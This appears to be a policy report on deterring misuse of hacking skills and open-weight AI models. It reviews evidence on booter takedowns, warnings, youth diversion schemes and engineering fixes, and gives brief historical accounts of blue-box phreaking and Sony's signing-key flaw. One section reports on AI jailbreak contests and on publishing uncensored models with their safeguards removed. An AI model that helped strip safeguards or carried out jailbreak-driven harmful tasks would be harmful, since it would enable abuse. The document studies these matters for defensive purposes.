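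*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, 2026) found in October that GLM-5.3 was about as good at hacking as the best hosted models had been six or seven months earlier. This doesn't necessarily mean the gap has widened since July, because Epoch AI and the UK institute use different tests. Either way, defenders have roughly half a year after a new hacking ability appears in hosted models before it appears in models that nobody can withdraw. People who rely on a home computer will wait longer, but Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card caught up with the best models within a year.

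None of these tests measured the ability to kill people. An attack that shut down a hospital could kill people, but an attacker would have to find such a target, get past people trying to stop them, and do enough damage that staff couldn't work around it.

There is less evidence on biology. For its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the American company Reflection AI gave 13 open-weight models, including its own Beam, 200 questions about routine laboratory work in molecular biology. Each question offered at least four statements, and a model had to choose all the correct ones and no others. The models scored between 43% and 59%. A score of 33% beats the typical expert answering questions in their own field. So all 13 models had more of this knowledge than most specialists, at least as far as a written test can measure it.

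The models may still be unable to guide someone through an attack. Reflection AI notes that the test can't show whether a model could complete laboratory work or help a person do it better. A hacking agent can carry out an attack itself, but a person who wants to spread a disease still has to get materials and handle them competently. Aum Shinrikyo's scientists failed at this even with plenty of money.

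Open-weight models are also behind in biology, although it is harder to say by how many months. *BioStudyBench* (2026) tested whether models could reach the published results of 25 biomedical studies that were too recent to be in their training data. Open-weight models passed 26% of the tasks from prior knowledge alone, and hosted models passed 40%. When the models could analyse the studies' data, the figures were 70% and 89%. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, passed 81%, compared with 95% for the best hosted models. These were ordinary research tasks, unrelated to weapons. The UK institute warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results, so we shouldn't assume that the same lag applies to biology.

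CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. But CAISI didn't check whether the answers were right, so the finding doesn't show whether the model could help a would-be attacker. A confident wrong answer could waste the attacker's time.

Reflection AI rated Beam's effect on biological risk as "Limited", meaning that Beam does not materially add to the threat from comparable open-weight models. This is a reasonable way to judge one release, since withholding Beam would achieve little if people could download something just as capable. But a new model passes this test if it is about as dangerous as the ones already available, and those keep improving, so every developer could pass while open-weight models as a group became much more dangerous.

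## Did arrests, takedowns and warnings deter hackers and virus writers?

If the threat of punishment deters people from trying to misuse a dangerous capability, that capability will probably do less harm. Police were arresting virus writers by the 1990s, and since about 2015 they have also targeted booter services and their customers. Researchers have tried to measure the effects by asking hackers and by counting viruses and attacks before and after the police acted.

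### Virus writers after the Melissa arrest

In April 1999, police arrested David L. Smith, who had written the Melissa virus and faced up to 40 years in prison. Some people in the security industry hoped his case would frighten other virus writers into stopping. Gordon (2000), in *Virus Writers*, looked for signs of this before Smith was sentenced.

All 11 virus writers and distributors in the survey said the arrest had made no difference to their community and would make none in the long term. Eight of the antivirus researchers thought it had made a difference, seven thought it hadn't, and one wasn't sure.

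The virus writers' longer answers were less dismissive. One thought the arrest had probably scared off a few beginners who had been thinking of writing viruses for fun. Another said some authors had become more careful about sharing or signing their work. A third said virus writers had lost a server where they used to meet, and that people were now afraid to release information. The survey could easily have missed anyone who had quit or never started, so 11 flat denials are weak evidence that the arrest deterred nobody.

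Gordon also checked the WildList, a monthly record of viruses known to be spreading, and saw no obvious drop in new entries after Smith's arrest or three other well-known cases. This comparison would probably have missed a small effect, because the monthly figures were erratic, a virus can take months to spread, and there might have been even more new viruses without the arrests. The figures also began in January 1996, two months after a British court jailed the virus writer Christopher Pile for 18 months, so Gordon could not compare the months before and after his sentence.

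Viruses also remained easy to find. In March 2000, 65 of the first 1,000 Google results for "virii", hackers' plural of "virus", led to sites that offered viruses. In August, 102 of the first 360 did. Gordon checked fewer results in August, but even if all 65 of the March sites had been among the first 360 results, the share would still have risen from 18% to 28%. Some site owners wrote that they had removed their viruses for fear of the law. Others opened new sites, including one in the Netherlands, where distributing viruses was illegal.

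For the last part of the study, Gordon questioned 161 people as they arrived at DEFCON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, early on the first day while they were still sober. She asked whether a ban on writing self-replicating code would make them more or less likely to write it. A sizeable group said it would make them more likely to, mostly because they thought such a law would violate free speech. Gordon concluded that a ban might create more virus writers than it deterred. She favoured spending the money on education and prosecuting only people who clearly meant to cause damage.

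A backlash is plausible, but people in a conference foyer risked nothing by saying they would write a virus to protest a hypothetical law. Perhaps few of them ever wrote one.

Virus writers also had little idea what would happen if police identified them. In 1999, Smith faced decades in prison. The same year, a man in Taiwan admitted writing the destructive CIH virus, but prosecutors couldn't charge him at first because no victim had made a formal complaint, and technology companies competed to hire him.

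### The chance of being caught

One of the antivirus researchers in Gordon's survey, Dyer, compared virus writing to smoking in Hong Kong's lifts. The fine was HK$5,000, but Dyer often smelled smoke and had never heard of anyone paying it. Dyer thought a HK$100 fine would soon end the practice if at least half of the smokers were caught.

In deterrence theory, people respond to the chance of punishment as well as its severity, and to the chance they think they face, which may be far from the real one. If inspectors catch one smoker in 1,000, a HK$5,000 fine costs each smoker an average of HK$5. If they catch half, a HK$100 fine costs each smoker an average of HK$50. One of the virus writers Gordon studied said that virus writers worried more about being caught than about what came afterwards.

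Hackers have had good reason to think they would probably escape punishment. *To Catch a Hacker*, a report by the American think tank Third Way, describes the likelihood of catching and punishing a malicious hacker as close to zero. *The Economics of Computer Hacking* judges US policy largely effective, but it relies on economic theory about what fame-seekers and profit-seekers want, so its conclusion depends on hackers behaving as the theory predicts.

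Paying informants can raise the chance that virus writers are caught. In November 2003, Microsoft set aside $5 million for rewards and offered $250,000 for help in convicting whoever wrote particular worms. The following May, people who knew Sven Jaschan approached the company, and German police arrested him about a week after his Sasser worm began to spread. A German security company had already hired him by the time a court gave him a 21-month suspended sentence in 2005 and Microsoft paid two informants.

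Rewards are well suited to catching people who write viruses for status. To be admired, a virus writer has to tell somebody, and a reward gives that person a reason to talk to the police. Someone who works for money can keep quiet, which may be partly why similar rewards for identifying whoever wrote the SoBig and Mydoom worms led to no publicly known arrests. Jaschan's case shows that a reward can help catch a virus writer, but nobody seems to have measured whether it deterred others.

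### Comparing countries

News of an arrest may affect hackers whom the police never contact. Png and Wang (2007), in *The Deterrent Effect of Enforcement Against Computer Hackers*, collected 49 news reports of arrests, convictions and sentences in eight countries between 2004 and 2006. They forecast how many attacks would normally come from each country, based on its unemployment rate and newly published software flaws. They compared this forecast with the attacks recorded from seven days before each report to seven days after.

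Attacks averaged 36% below the forecast, from 10% below in the United States to 85% below in Spain. There are good reasons to doubt the size of this effect. The window began a week before the news came out, the forecast used only 68 days of earlier data, and some countries had very few cases. When Png and Wang added another week, the effect shrank substantially in five countries, including the United States and Britain. It grew in Spain and the Netherlands, for which they had no good explanation.

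Researchers who later applied the same method found only limited evidence that enforcement reduces attacks from the country where it happens, and much stronger evidence that American enforcement increases attacks from other countries. Some hackers may have moved their work abroad, or just routed it through computers there.

In *Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation*, Hui, Kim and Wang (2017) also found signs of displacement. They studied the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a treaty whose members agree to outlaw hacking and help each other investigate it. Their data covered attacks that flood a target with traffic, in 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. Enforcing the treaty was associated with a fall of at least 11.8% in attacks.

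In its summary of the study, the Hong Kong university HKUST (2017) puts the fall at up to 68.7% in countries that enforced the whole treaty, which would be 96 fewer victims per country per day. But attacks did not fall in countries that had opted out of parts of it, and they increased in countries that didn't enforce it at all. Opting out of preserving computer data for foreign investigators was associated with more attacks, so attackers may care whether police in different countries cooperate.

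Countries that enforce a treaty on cybercrime probably differ in other ways from those that don't. For example, they may have been improving their computer security at the same time, which would also have reduced attacks. The law may also have less effect on the people who matter most. In an article for Singapore Management University, Wang told Sim that legislation seems less effective against hackers who take over computers to launch large attacks later.

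### Five years of attacks by booters

Booters make it easier to study deterrence, because their customers launch thousands of attacks a week and researchers can count many of them. Booter operators interviewed by researchers in 2014 weren't worried about the police. Over the next five years, police arrested operators, visited customers at home and seized websites.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) measured how the number of attacks changed. Many booters send small requests with a forged return address to badly configured computers, which then send much larger replies to the victim. The researchers had five years of records from decoy computers that looked usable for such attacks and logged the intended victims.

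The researchers also had running totals that booters displayed on their websites. Booters have an obvious reason to exaggerate, so the researchers checked for invented figures. They excluded one booter whose totals were repeatedly multiples of 1,000, and found that the other large booters' figures varied as real data would. The figures from the two sources also fell at the same times.

Attacks had been growing steadily since mid-2016 and changed with the seasons, partly because customers are busier during school holidays. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore be misleading. The researchers used negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary more than they would if each event were independent. In simplified form, their model is:

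*log(expected attacks per week) = baseline + growth trend + time of year + intervention*

Because the model uses logarithms, each term multiplies the expected number of attacks. The growth trend added about 1% a week. The term for an FBI operation in December 2018 was −0.393, which multiplies the expected number by e^−0.393, or about 0.675, so there were about 32% fewer attacks than expected.

The model found five periods in which attacks were clearly below the expected level:

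| Event | Fall in attacks | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Hack Forums closes its booter market, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing over the vDOS booter, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Takedown of the Webstresser booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing of a Mirai author and other events, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 website addresses, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

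Hack Forums was a large English-language hacking forum where Mirai's author had published its code. The forum's owner closed the section for booters after a call from an FBI agent. Customers lost a market and a place to compare services and discuss methods. Some people moved to a new forum, which attracted almost 800 members before it closed in April 2018.

The FBI's operation in December 2018 took seven booters offline, including two of the three largest, and police arrested three operators. The biggest surviving booter ended up with about 60% of the market. Attacks began to grow again in March, when one of the closed booters returned under a similar name.

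Webstresser had been the largest booter, but its closure had a shorter effect. Smaller booters had been reselling its attacks, so some disappeared with it. Attacks in the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, rose by 146%, presumably in revenge.

The court cases are harder to interpret, since the largest fall in the table, 40%, followed the Mirai sentence. Collier and colleagues concluded that publicity about court cases had no consistent effect. Attacks fell in some countries and not others, and their model showed no clear drop after the sentencing of the people behind two booters, LizardStresser and Titaniumstresser. Several other things were happening in October 2018, but the 40% fall still needs an explanation. Either the Mirai sentence frightened a lot of people for a while, or something else can reduce attacks as much as an FBI operation does.

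### What the attack counts can't prove

The second possibility is a problem for the whole study, because the researchers looked for periods when attacks fell and then matched them to events. Their timeline lists 12 police actions, court cases and closures in less than three years, so a fall that happened by chance would often have come soon after one of them.

Some of the effects also overlap. In December 2016, during the 13 weeks after Hack Forums closed its market, police in 13 countries arrested 34 people and questioned 101 suspects in an operation against booter customers. The operation may have kept attacks low for longer. The fall that began in October 2018 lasted until about the day of the FBI's operation, so part of the FBI's apparent success may have been a continuation of whatever started in October.

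The differences between countries are better evidence that police actions had an effect. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks fell clearly in the United States, Germany and Poland but not in Russia, where operators have less reason to fear arrest by Western police. France, which has its own French-language booters, showed no clear fall after the FBI's operation. A worldwide change in gaming or internet traffic would not easily explain these differences.

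But we can't tell from attack counts how many people gave up. A 30% fall could mean that 30% of customers stopped, that all of them attacked less often, or that the remaining booters couldn't handle the extra customers. People may also have switched to methods that the decoy computers couldn't detect. After the FBI's operation, the decoys recorded little growth, while the totals on booters' websites rose again from March 2019. The researchers think booters had started using botnets instead.

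Collier and colleagues returned to the same data in *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing* (2021), adding interviews with police and booter operators. They again found that arrests and sentences had little lasting effect. One reason is that police can only arrest people in their own country or one that cooperates, while customers can buy from a booter anywhere. When police remove one operator, customers move to the others. Closing many sites at once, or closing the place where customers find out about booters, leaves them with fewer alternatives.

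### Warnings

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning people in Britain who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. The adverts cost only a few thousand pounds.

Attacks on British targets stopped growing for seven or eight months. To compare countries of different sizes, Collier and colleagues set attacks in June 2016 to 100 for each country and measured how steeply they rose. Britain's slope fell from 3.2 in 2017 to −0.1 during the advertising campaign, while the United States' slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8. Attacks on British targets rose sharply in August, after the adverts had ended, and then began to grow again.

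The comparison with the United States makes this stronger evidence than a fall in one country would be. British and American customers use many of the same forums, so most other changes should have affected both. But a British court sentenced a man over the vDOS booter in the same month that the adverts began, and that news may also have deterred some people in Britain. The study also recorded the locations of victims rather than attackers, though the two are probably often in the same country. Police in other European countries later ran similar adverts, with mixed and short-lived results.

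If the adverts worked, they probably did so by correcting the common belief that booters were legal, or at least that nobody would prosecute their customers. Someone who already knew that an attack was a crime would have learned nothing from them. This would explain why attacks stopped increasing but didn't fall, since the adverts would have put off new customers and made little difference to existing ones.

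A warning may also deter someone who has already broken in. Maimon and colleagues tested this in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (2014). They set up decoy computers, some of which showed intruders a warning. The first experiment had 86 computers and 1,058 break-ins, and the second had 502 and 3,768.

The warning shortened intruders' visits, but it didn't make them leave immediately or reduce the number of break-ins. Criminologists call this restrictive deterrence, in which people still commit the offence but limit it to reduce their risk. The effect on repeat visits was weaker on computers with faster connections, perhaps because these were more useful to the intruders and so worth a greater risk.

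This experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than the booter studies because the researchers controlled which computers showed the warning. But a shorter visit isn't necessarily less harmful, since someone might need only two minutes to install a malicious program.

### The takedowns of 2022 and 2023

Police then combined takedowns with warnings on a much larger scale. On 14 December 2022, the FBI seized the website addresses of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. American authorities charged six people, and British police arrested an 18-year-old. The National Crime Agency had also set up fake booters, which showed a warning to people who tried to register. On 5 May 2023, police seized the addresses of 11 booters, nine of which had come back after the December seizures.

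In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied the results with much better data than earlier researchers had. They worked with the police and hosted the page shown to visitors to the seized sites, so they could count the visits. They also had attack records from the network company Netscout and two networks of decoy computers, Hopscotch and AmpPot, and the attack totals shown on booters' websites.

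The researchers reported that attacks fell by 20% to 40% after the first wave of booter takedowns, for about six weeks at most. *Taking Down Booters*, their own summary on Light Blue Touchpaper, says that attacks in some of the data then rose above their earlier level. The second wave had no clear effect on attacks in any of the four data sources.

Even the first effect may owe a lot to Christmas. Vu and colleagues used the same kind of model as the 2019 study and included Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown, as a comparison. Converting their results to percentages gives:

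| Source of data | After the December 2022 takedowns | Around Christmas 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoys | 39% fewer attacks | 37% fewer |
| AmpPot decoys | 43% fewer | No clear change |
| Netscout, for the kind of attack booters typically sell | 16% fewer | 18% fewer |
| Booters' own totals | 13% fewer | No clear change |

In two of the four sources, attacks fell about as much at Christmas without a takedown as with one. Only the 2022 fall appeared in all four, which suggests that the takedowns had some effect. Vu and colleagues treat the measured fall as an upper limit on that effect. The FBI's 2018 operation also came just before Christmas, so part of the fall that followed may have been seasonal too, although the study of that operation used a model that adjusted for the time of year.

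### Why attacks recovered

Of the 48 booters that police closed in December, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours. Most used a nearly identical web address. All 11 closed in May returned, half of them within 42 hours. Some operators kept spare addresses ready, and those whose sites had been closed before got newly bought addresses working faster.

But most customers did not follow these booters to their new addresses, which attracted 80% to 90% fewer visits than the old ones had. If attacks recovered while these booters stayed quiet, their customers must have gone elsewhere. Small new booters seem to have taken much of the business. Two large booters, which carried out more than half of the attacks that booters reported, had survived both waves.

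About a quarter of visitors to the seized sites went to more than one of them, so many customers already knew where else to look. Hardly any hid their location, even though they were trying to buy an illegal service: less than 3% of visits came through a public proxy or similar service. These customers would be easy to frighten if they believed police were watching, and the fake booters were meant to convince them of that. The fake sites received about 7,000 visits over two months, but interest died down within about a week.

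The long campaign may have changed what hackers believe more than the number of attacks. In earlier research on Hack Forums, people mostly talked about how unskilled the British police were. After the takedowns, a few posts showed more fear of arrest, and Vu and colleagues found little sign that people there still thought booters were legal. But the forum had been turning away from technical hacking towards quick ways to make money, so some of the people who used to defend booters may have left.

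Some operators did give up. Of the 48 booters closed in December, 23 never returned, and two of their operators openly said they were leaving. One of them advertised the booter's source code for sale, and someone in the closed booters' channels offered to do cheap programming jobs. Other operators had quit a few weeks before the first wave. Losing the website may have been reason enough to stop for those already tired of answering customers' complaints. The ones who came back after December were presumably more committed, which would help explain why the takedowns in May had so little effect on them.

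## Did legal outlets and better engineering do more than punishment?

Closing booters left many of their customers still wanting to knock people offline. Legal outlets try to address that desire by giving people a lawful way to get what they enjoy about hacking. Engineering changes make a particular kind of attack impossible or much harder.

### Legal outlets for hackers

In a typical "capture the flag" hacking contest, players break into computers that the organisers have deliberately made vulnerable and look for hidden text. The contest provides a challenge, a public ranking and often a team. A bug bounty, which a company pays to someone who reports a security flaw in its products, offers real targets as well as money. Neither contests nor bounties have much appeal for someone who enjoys annoying people.

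These outlets depend on owners who tolerate hackers. Dutch volunteers have been finding and reporting flaws since the 1980s, and *From Criminal to Crucial Participation* describes how the authorities first treated them as criminals and later relied on them.

Britain's National Crime Agency runs the Cyber Choices programme for people who show signs of getting into cybercrime. Some get only a letter or a police visit. Others are invited to a day-long workshop on the law, training and jobs, and young people must bring a parent or guardian. The agency has also given participants access to an online platform where they can test their skills safely.

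Six of the 1,041 people referred to the programme (0.58%) had a proven new computer offence, but the evaluation had no comparison group. The National Crime Agency instead compared this rate with a national survey's estimate that 1.14% of teenagers persist in cyber offending, and concluded that participants reoffended at about half the benchmark rate. But with only six cases, the margin of error runs from 0.3% to 1.3%, which includes the benchmark. The survey also counted offending that teenagers admitted, while the evaluation counted only proven offences.

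The results for crime in general look more impressive, with 13.8% of participants committing a new offence of some kind, compared with national reoffending rates of 25.8% for adults and 32.9% for juveniles. However, the national rates cover people who already have a conviction or a formal caution, while a school can refer a pupil who has only got round its internet filter. Many of those pupils would probably not have offended anyway.

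Better evidence comes from other kinds of youth crime. A Campbell Collaboration review, which the agency cites, found that police-led diversion reduced reoffending by an average of 13% compared with the usual criminal process. At the national juvenile rate, that would mean a fall from 32.9% to 28.6%. That reduction is useful but much smaller than the gap between Cyber Choices and its benchmarks.

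### Workshops compared with warnings

In *An evaluation of police interventions for cybercrime prevention*, Bada, Hutchings and colleagues (2023) tried to find out whether the workshops did more than a warning. They invited 182 people who had been through the British programme to take a survey, and 23 did. Thirteen said they had offended for fun, twelve for the challenge and two for money, so these were largely the people a legal outlet should suit.

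The researchers scored how often each person had offended before and after the police contacted them. The average score fell from 10.8 to 0.5 among the 12 who had been to a workshop, and from 2.6 to 0.6 among the 11 who had not. The groups did not clearly differ afterwards.

Perhaps the workshops worked better, since the people who went to them seem to have started with more offences and ended up at the same level. But police had also visited 10 of the 12, and the visit alone may have been enough. Some people had stopped before the police arrived. One explained, "Grew up...", and another said he was "too lazy tbh". People who were still offending had good reason to ignore the survey or lie in it, although it was anonymous.

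Few people reported using the legal outlets they had heard about. Two had entered capture-the-flag contests, and there was one report each of an apprenticeship, a full-time job and an online course. Bada and colleagues recommended a trial that would randomly assign people to get either a workshop or only a letter or visit.

The Netherlands has a more intensive scheme called Hack_Right for first-time offenders aged 12 to 23, according to CyberScoop's *Teenage hackers are offered a second chance under European experiment*. It can replace an ordinary punishment or be added to one. Computer Weekly's *Young Dutch cyber criminals get re-education rather than jail time* reports that participants work with the IT departments of private companies. They learn ethical hacking, which means breaking into systems with the owner's permission, and have to reflect on their offence.

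The Hague University of Applied Sciences' *Hack_Right* summarises an evaluation of the scheme's first 14 placements, based on 28 interviews. The people running the placements were generally satisfied, but the young hackers were more critical. The published version, *An alternative intervention for juvenile hackers?* (2023), concluded that the scheme needed a firmer theory and more consistent delivery. The evaluation did not measure reoffending, so it can't show whether Hack_Right works.

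Evidence on broader training schemes is no stronger. Ecorys' *Cyber Discovery Evaluation* covers four years of a British programme that taught young people computer security, but it relies mostly on feedback from participants, club leaders, schools and industry. Such feedback can show that teenagers enjoyed the lessons and learned from them, but not that any would otherwise have committed a crime.

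### Do legal outlets reach offenders?

A legal outlet can be popular without diverting anyone. *Jong ICT-talent op het rechte pad houden* (Andriessen, van Leuken and van ’t Hoff-de Goede, 2024) shows this problem in a voluntary one-day event that the Dutch police designed for people aged 12 to 25 who were good with computers and inclined to test legal limits. Across three editions, young people completed 736 online assessments, the organisers invited 403 people, and 97 came.

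The organisers often invited people with low risk scores because those people were highly skilled. Police involvement may also have kept away people who were already breaking the law. The organisers advertised the event as a day for talented people and didn't mention crime. The researchers left the event's name out of their report so that anyone who searched for it wouldn't immediately find a study of potential offenders.

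Andriessen and colleagues also saw risks in bringing these young people together. Some participants boasted about their criminal skills, and one speaker demonstrated a hacking device without stressing that it was for ethical hacking. Most participants liked the event and said it had motivated them to use their skills well, but nobody has measured its effect on crime.

People who take up ethical hacking on their own initiative may have different motives from offenders. *Why do young people start and continue with ethical hacking?* (2023) reports interviews with 15 people who started before they were 18. They were interested in computers from an early age, wanted to make systems safer, and thought they had a moral duty to report flaws. Praise from system owners encouraged them to continue. Most people like this would probably never have become criminals, though a bad response might have discouraged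 them from reporting flaws.

Some people use their computer skills legally and still commit crimes. The Dutch students who most often used their skills to help others also admitted to more kinds of computer offence. According to ZeroSecurity, one man committed cybercrime while working for a security company and volunteering for the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), which finds and reports flaws. DIVD (2023) said it had suspected nothing and found no concrete evidence that he had misused its knowledge or systems. His challenging work, colleagues and respectable place in the field did not stop him, though a single case doesn't show how often this happens.

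### Contests for breaking AI models

AI companies and independent platforms now pay people to find jailbreaks. The table shows three contests from 2025.

| Contest | Participation | Prize money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | 339 people | $55,000 | Four people passed all eight levels |
| UK AI Security Institute and Gray Swan, March–April | 1.8 million attempts | $171,800 | 62,000 successful attempts |
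| OpenAI, August | More than 5,900 people | $500,000 | Judges chose ten winners from over 600 teams |

In the second contest, people tried to make AI agents do any of 44 harmful things. The company that hosted it, Gray Swan (2025), kept the names of the 22 models secret during the contest. About 3.4% of attempts succeeded, and the prizes averaged less than $3 per success. Most people evidently did not take part to earn a good hourly wage, so the contest probably satisfied a liking for challenge, competition or attention.

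OpenAI's contest used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that could run on most laptops and desktops with 16GB of memory, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Anyone with such a computer could take part at home. But *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* (Weedon, 2025) notes that OpenAI wanted "novel" flaws, so the contest suited people who invent jailbreaks and offered nothing to the much larger number who copy them.

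The known winners were mostly professionals. Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance software, was in the top ten. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports that a university research group was in the top 20. A winner of an earlier contest, held at the DEF CON hacker conference on the open model OLMo, wrote about it for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. None of these people looks like someone whom a prize diverted from crime, but winners are a poor guide to everyone who entered.

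The organizers of the three contests don't seem to have checked what entrants did before or afterwards, so there is no evidence that the contests diverted anyone. People still published many more uncensored models a few months after OpenAI's contest, when Heretic made this easy. That is a weak test of whether contests divert people, because OpenAI's rewarded finding flaws, while makers of uncensored models want to change a model and share it. Someone who objects to safeguards on principle has no reason to help a company improve them. A bounty with a secrecy agreement is also unattractive to anyone who jailbreaks models for status, since the winner can't show off the result.

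The contests may still reduce harm if companies fix the flaws contestants find, though a fix to an open-weight model can only improve the next release.

### How telephone companies ended phreaking

The history of phone phreaking shows that engineering can reduce misuse without changing anyone's motives. Phreaks were hobbyists who explored the telephone network and made free calls, mostly between the late 1950s and the early 1980s. They could do this because American long-distance lines carried control signals in the same channel as voices. A 2,600-hertz tone meant a line was idle.

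A phreak would dial a toll-free number, then play that tone into the telephone. The equipment at the other end reacted as if the caller had hung up. When the tone stopped, it waited for a new number, which the phreak supplied by playing the pairs of tones that stood for digits. The call went through, but the phreak's local exchange had recorded only a toll-free call, so there was no charge. A few people could whistle the first tone, but most used a "blue box", an electronic device that Steve Wozniak and Steve Jobs sold before they founded Apple.

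Police arrested phreaks throughout the 1960s and 1970s, but blue boxes, which imitated the phone network's control tones, still worked. In 1976 the telephone company AT&T began moving the control signals to separate data links between exchanges. Replacing the old equipment took years, and a few rural lines kept it for decades. Wherever the change was complete, playing the tones no longer worked for anyone, including people whom no threat of prison would have deterred.

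The new signalling network turned out to have flaws too, but nobody can exploit them by whistling into a telephone. Some phreaks moved on to computers, or to guessing the billing codes of AT&T's new competitors. Cheaper calls also made the old trick less valuable. So the new network ended one method, but we can't tell how many people stopped breaking into things because of it.

### Safer settings in Windows and Office

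Software companies did something similar when they changed default settings, which matter because most people keep them. In June 2000, after the Love Bug, Microsoft offered an update that made its e-mail program Outlook block attachments containing scripts. The Kournikova worm was such an attachment, but it still spread widely eight months later because many people had not installed the update. Later versions of Outlook blocked these files by default.

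In August 2004, three months after Sasser, Microsoft released a Windows XP update that turned on the built-in firewall by default. The firewall blocked the unwanted connections from other computers that worms like Sasser relied on. This may help explain why amateurs' conspicuous worms became rarer around that time, although another worm, Conficker, still infected millions of Windows computers from late 2008.

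Conficker also spread through USB sticks by using AutoRun, a Windows feature that could start a program when someone plugged a stick in. Microsoft disabled this for USB sticks in Windows 7, and in February 2011 it sent the same change to older versions. By May, Microsoft was finding infections by malware that abused AutoRun 59% less often on Windows XP than in 2010, and 74% less often on Vista. Other improvements may have contributed, but arrests can't easily explain a fall in one particular kind of infection.

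The effect of such a change can wear off, as it did with macros, the small programs inside documents that viruses such as Melissa used. From 1999, new versions of Word blocked macros by default unless they came from a trusted source, and macro viruses faded over the next few years. They returned in large numbers around 2014 because newer versions of Office let people turn macros on with one click. Criminals sent documents with a message saying that the recipient had to turn on macros to read them.

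In 2022 Microsoft began blocking macros in files from the internet and removed the button that let users enable them with one click. The security company Proofpoint found that criminals' use of macros in e-mail attachments fell by about two-thirds between October 2021 and June 2022. Much of this fall came before the new default had reached most users, so criminals seem to have reacted to Microsoft's announcement. But their use of other file types, such as disk images and shortcuts, rose by about 175%. People who attack for money will develop new methods, which a bored amateur with an old virus kit is less likely to do.

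### Did Linux protect the PlayStation 3?

Sony sold the PlayStation 3 from November 2006 with a feature, OtherOS, that let owners install Linux, a free operating system, and run their own programs. Sony left OtherOS out of a new model in 2009 and removed it from older consoles with an update on 1 April 2010. That December, the hacking group fail0verflow showed that it had broken the console's security. The group argued that skilled hobbyists usually break a console to run their own software, and that pirates then use their work to copy games. On this account, the PlayStation 3 stayed secure for so long because OtherOS already let those hobbyists run their own software.

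The timing partly fits. Hackers had broken the rival Xbox 360 and Nintendo Wii, which did not offer Linux, within about two years of their release. But George Hotz, already famous for unlocking the iPhone, published a serious attack on the PlayStation 3 in January 2010, more than two months before the update that removed Linux from older consoles. That removal therefore didn't start the attacks, though the new model's lack of Linux could still have provoked Hotz. He used Linux on the console to carry out his attack, so OtherOS gave attackers an opportunity even if it reduced some people's motive. Sony gave security as its reason for removing it.

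Money is another explanation. In August 2010 somebody began selling a USB device that let people play copied games, and its makers stood to profit from attacking the console whether or not it ran Linux. Pirates had less to gain early in the console's life, because it had fewer owners and blank Blu-ray discs were expensive.

Sony had also made a basic mistake that was waiting for someone to find it. The console ran only programs that carried a valid digital signature, which Sony made with a secret key. Leaving out some details, the calculation was:

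*s = (h + r × d) ÷ k*

Here *s* and *r* are the two parts of the signature, which anyone can read, and *h* is a number calculated from the program. The secret key is *d*, and *k* is a secret number that should be random and different for each signature. Sony used the same *k* every time, so two signed programs gave two equations with two unknowns, *d* and *k*, and fail0verflow could solve them for the key. The mistake would have been just as serious if Sony had kept Linux.

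So removing Linux probably gave some talented people a reason to look harder, as members of fail0verflow said it had. But wanting Linux back is a more respectable reason than wanting to beat Sony, and these hackers had broken other consoles before. Microsoft's Xbox One has let owners run their own programs since 2016 and resisted attack for unusually long, but it also had much better security. With so few consoles to compare, we can't separate the effect of giving hobbyists a legal outlet from the effect of good design.

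### What lasted

| Measure | What it changed | How long the effect lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Youth workshops and placements | Perhaps motive | Unknown |
| Hacking and jailbreak contests | Gave existing motives a legal outlet | Unknown |
| Linux on the PlayStation 3 | Perhaps motive | About three years at most |
| Separate telephone signalling | Opportunity | Permanently, for that trick |
| AutoRun disabled for USB sticks | Opportunity | Still in place |
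| Word's blocking of macros from 1999 | Opportunity | About 15 years |
| Blocking of internet macros in 2022 | Opportunity | Still in place, but criminals switched methods within months |

Engineering has by far the best record. Closing dozens of booters reduced attacks for only about six weeks, while moving phone signalling off the voice channel permanently ended the use of blue boxes. Legal outlets might also work better than punishment, but nobody has run a trial to test this. They are cheap, and those that find flaws are useful even if they divert nobody from illegal attacks.

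All the successful engineering changes reached the systems that people were attacking. AT&T owned the telephone exchanges, and Microsoft could send an update to hundreds of millions of computers, so people who wanted to break things had to deal with the new design.

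## Which deterrents can reach people who use open-weight models?

An engineering change ended blue boxes, but that kind of change can't reach an AI model that someone has already downloaded. The measures that worked against earlier hackers mostly relied on a user police could identify, a marketplace many people shared, a flaw somebody could fix, or an audience. Whether these still exist depends on what a person does with the model.

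Someone who removes a model's safeguards at home leaves no public trace. Publishing the modified model creates a web page with an account name, a date and a download count. Using it to harm someone also leaves evidence, such as a break-in that a company can investigate or a fake nude that the victim can report, although the evidence may not show which model the person used.

### What remains of the old levers

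Police could warn booter customers because the customers had to visit a website and pay, but people can run a model at home without doing either once they have downloaded it. Ollama's *Privacy Policy* states that the company has no access to what people ask on their own machines. The company collects IP addresses and records of which models people download, so police could trace some downloaders. But novelists, security teams and criminals download the same models. If one downloader in 10,000 were planning an attack, police who visited all of them would make 9,999 pointless visits for every useful one.

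Warning adverts may not help much either. The National Crime Agency could warn people that using a booter was a crime, but removing a model's safeguards is legal in most places. Similar adverts might be better at deterring people who search for ways to make sexual deepfakes, since many who make them see them as a joke and may not realise that sharing one can be illegal.

Uncensored models have shared marketplaces, chiefly Hugging Face. But someone who has downloaded a model never has to return, unlike a booter customer, who had to go back to the site for every attack.

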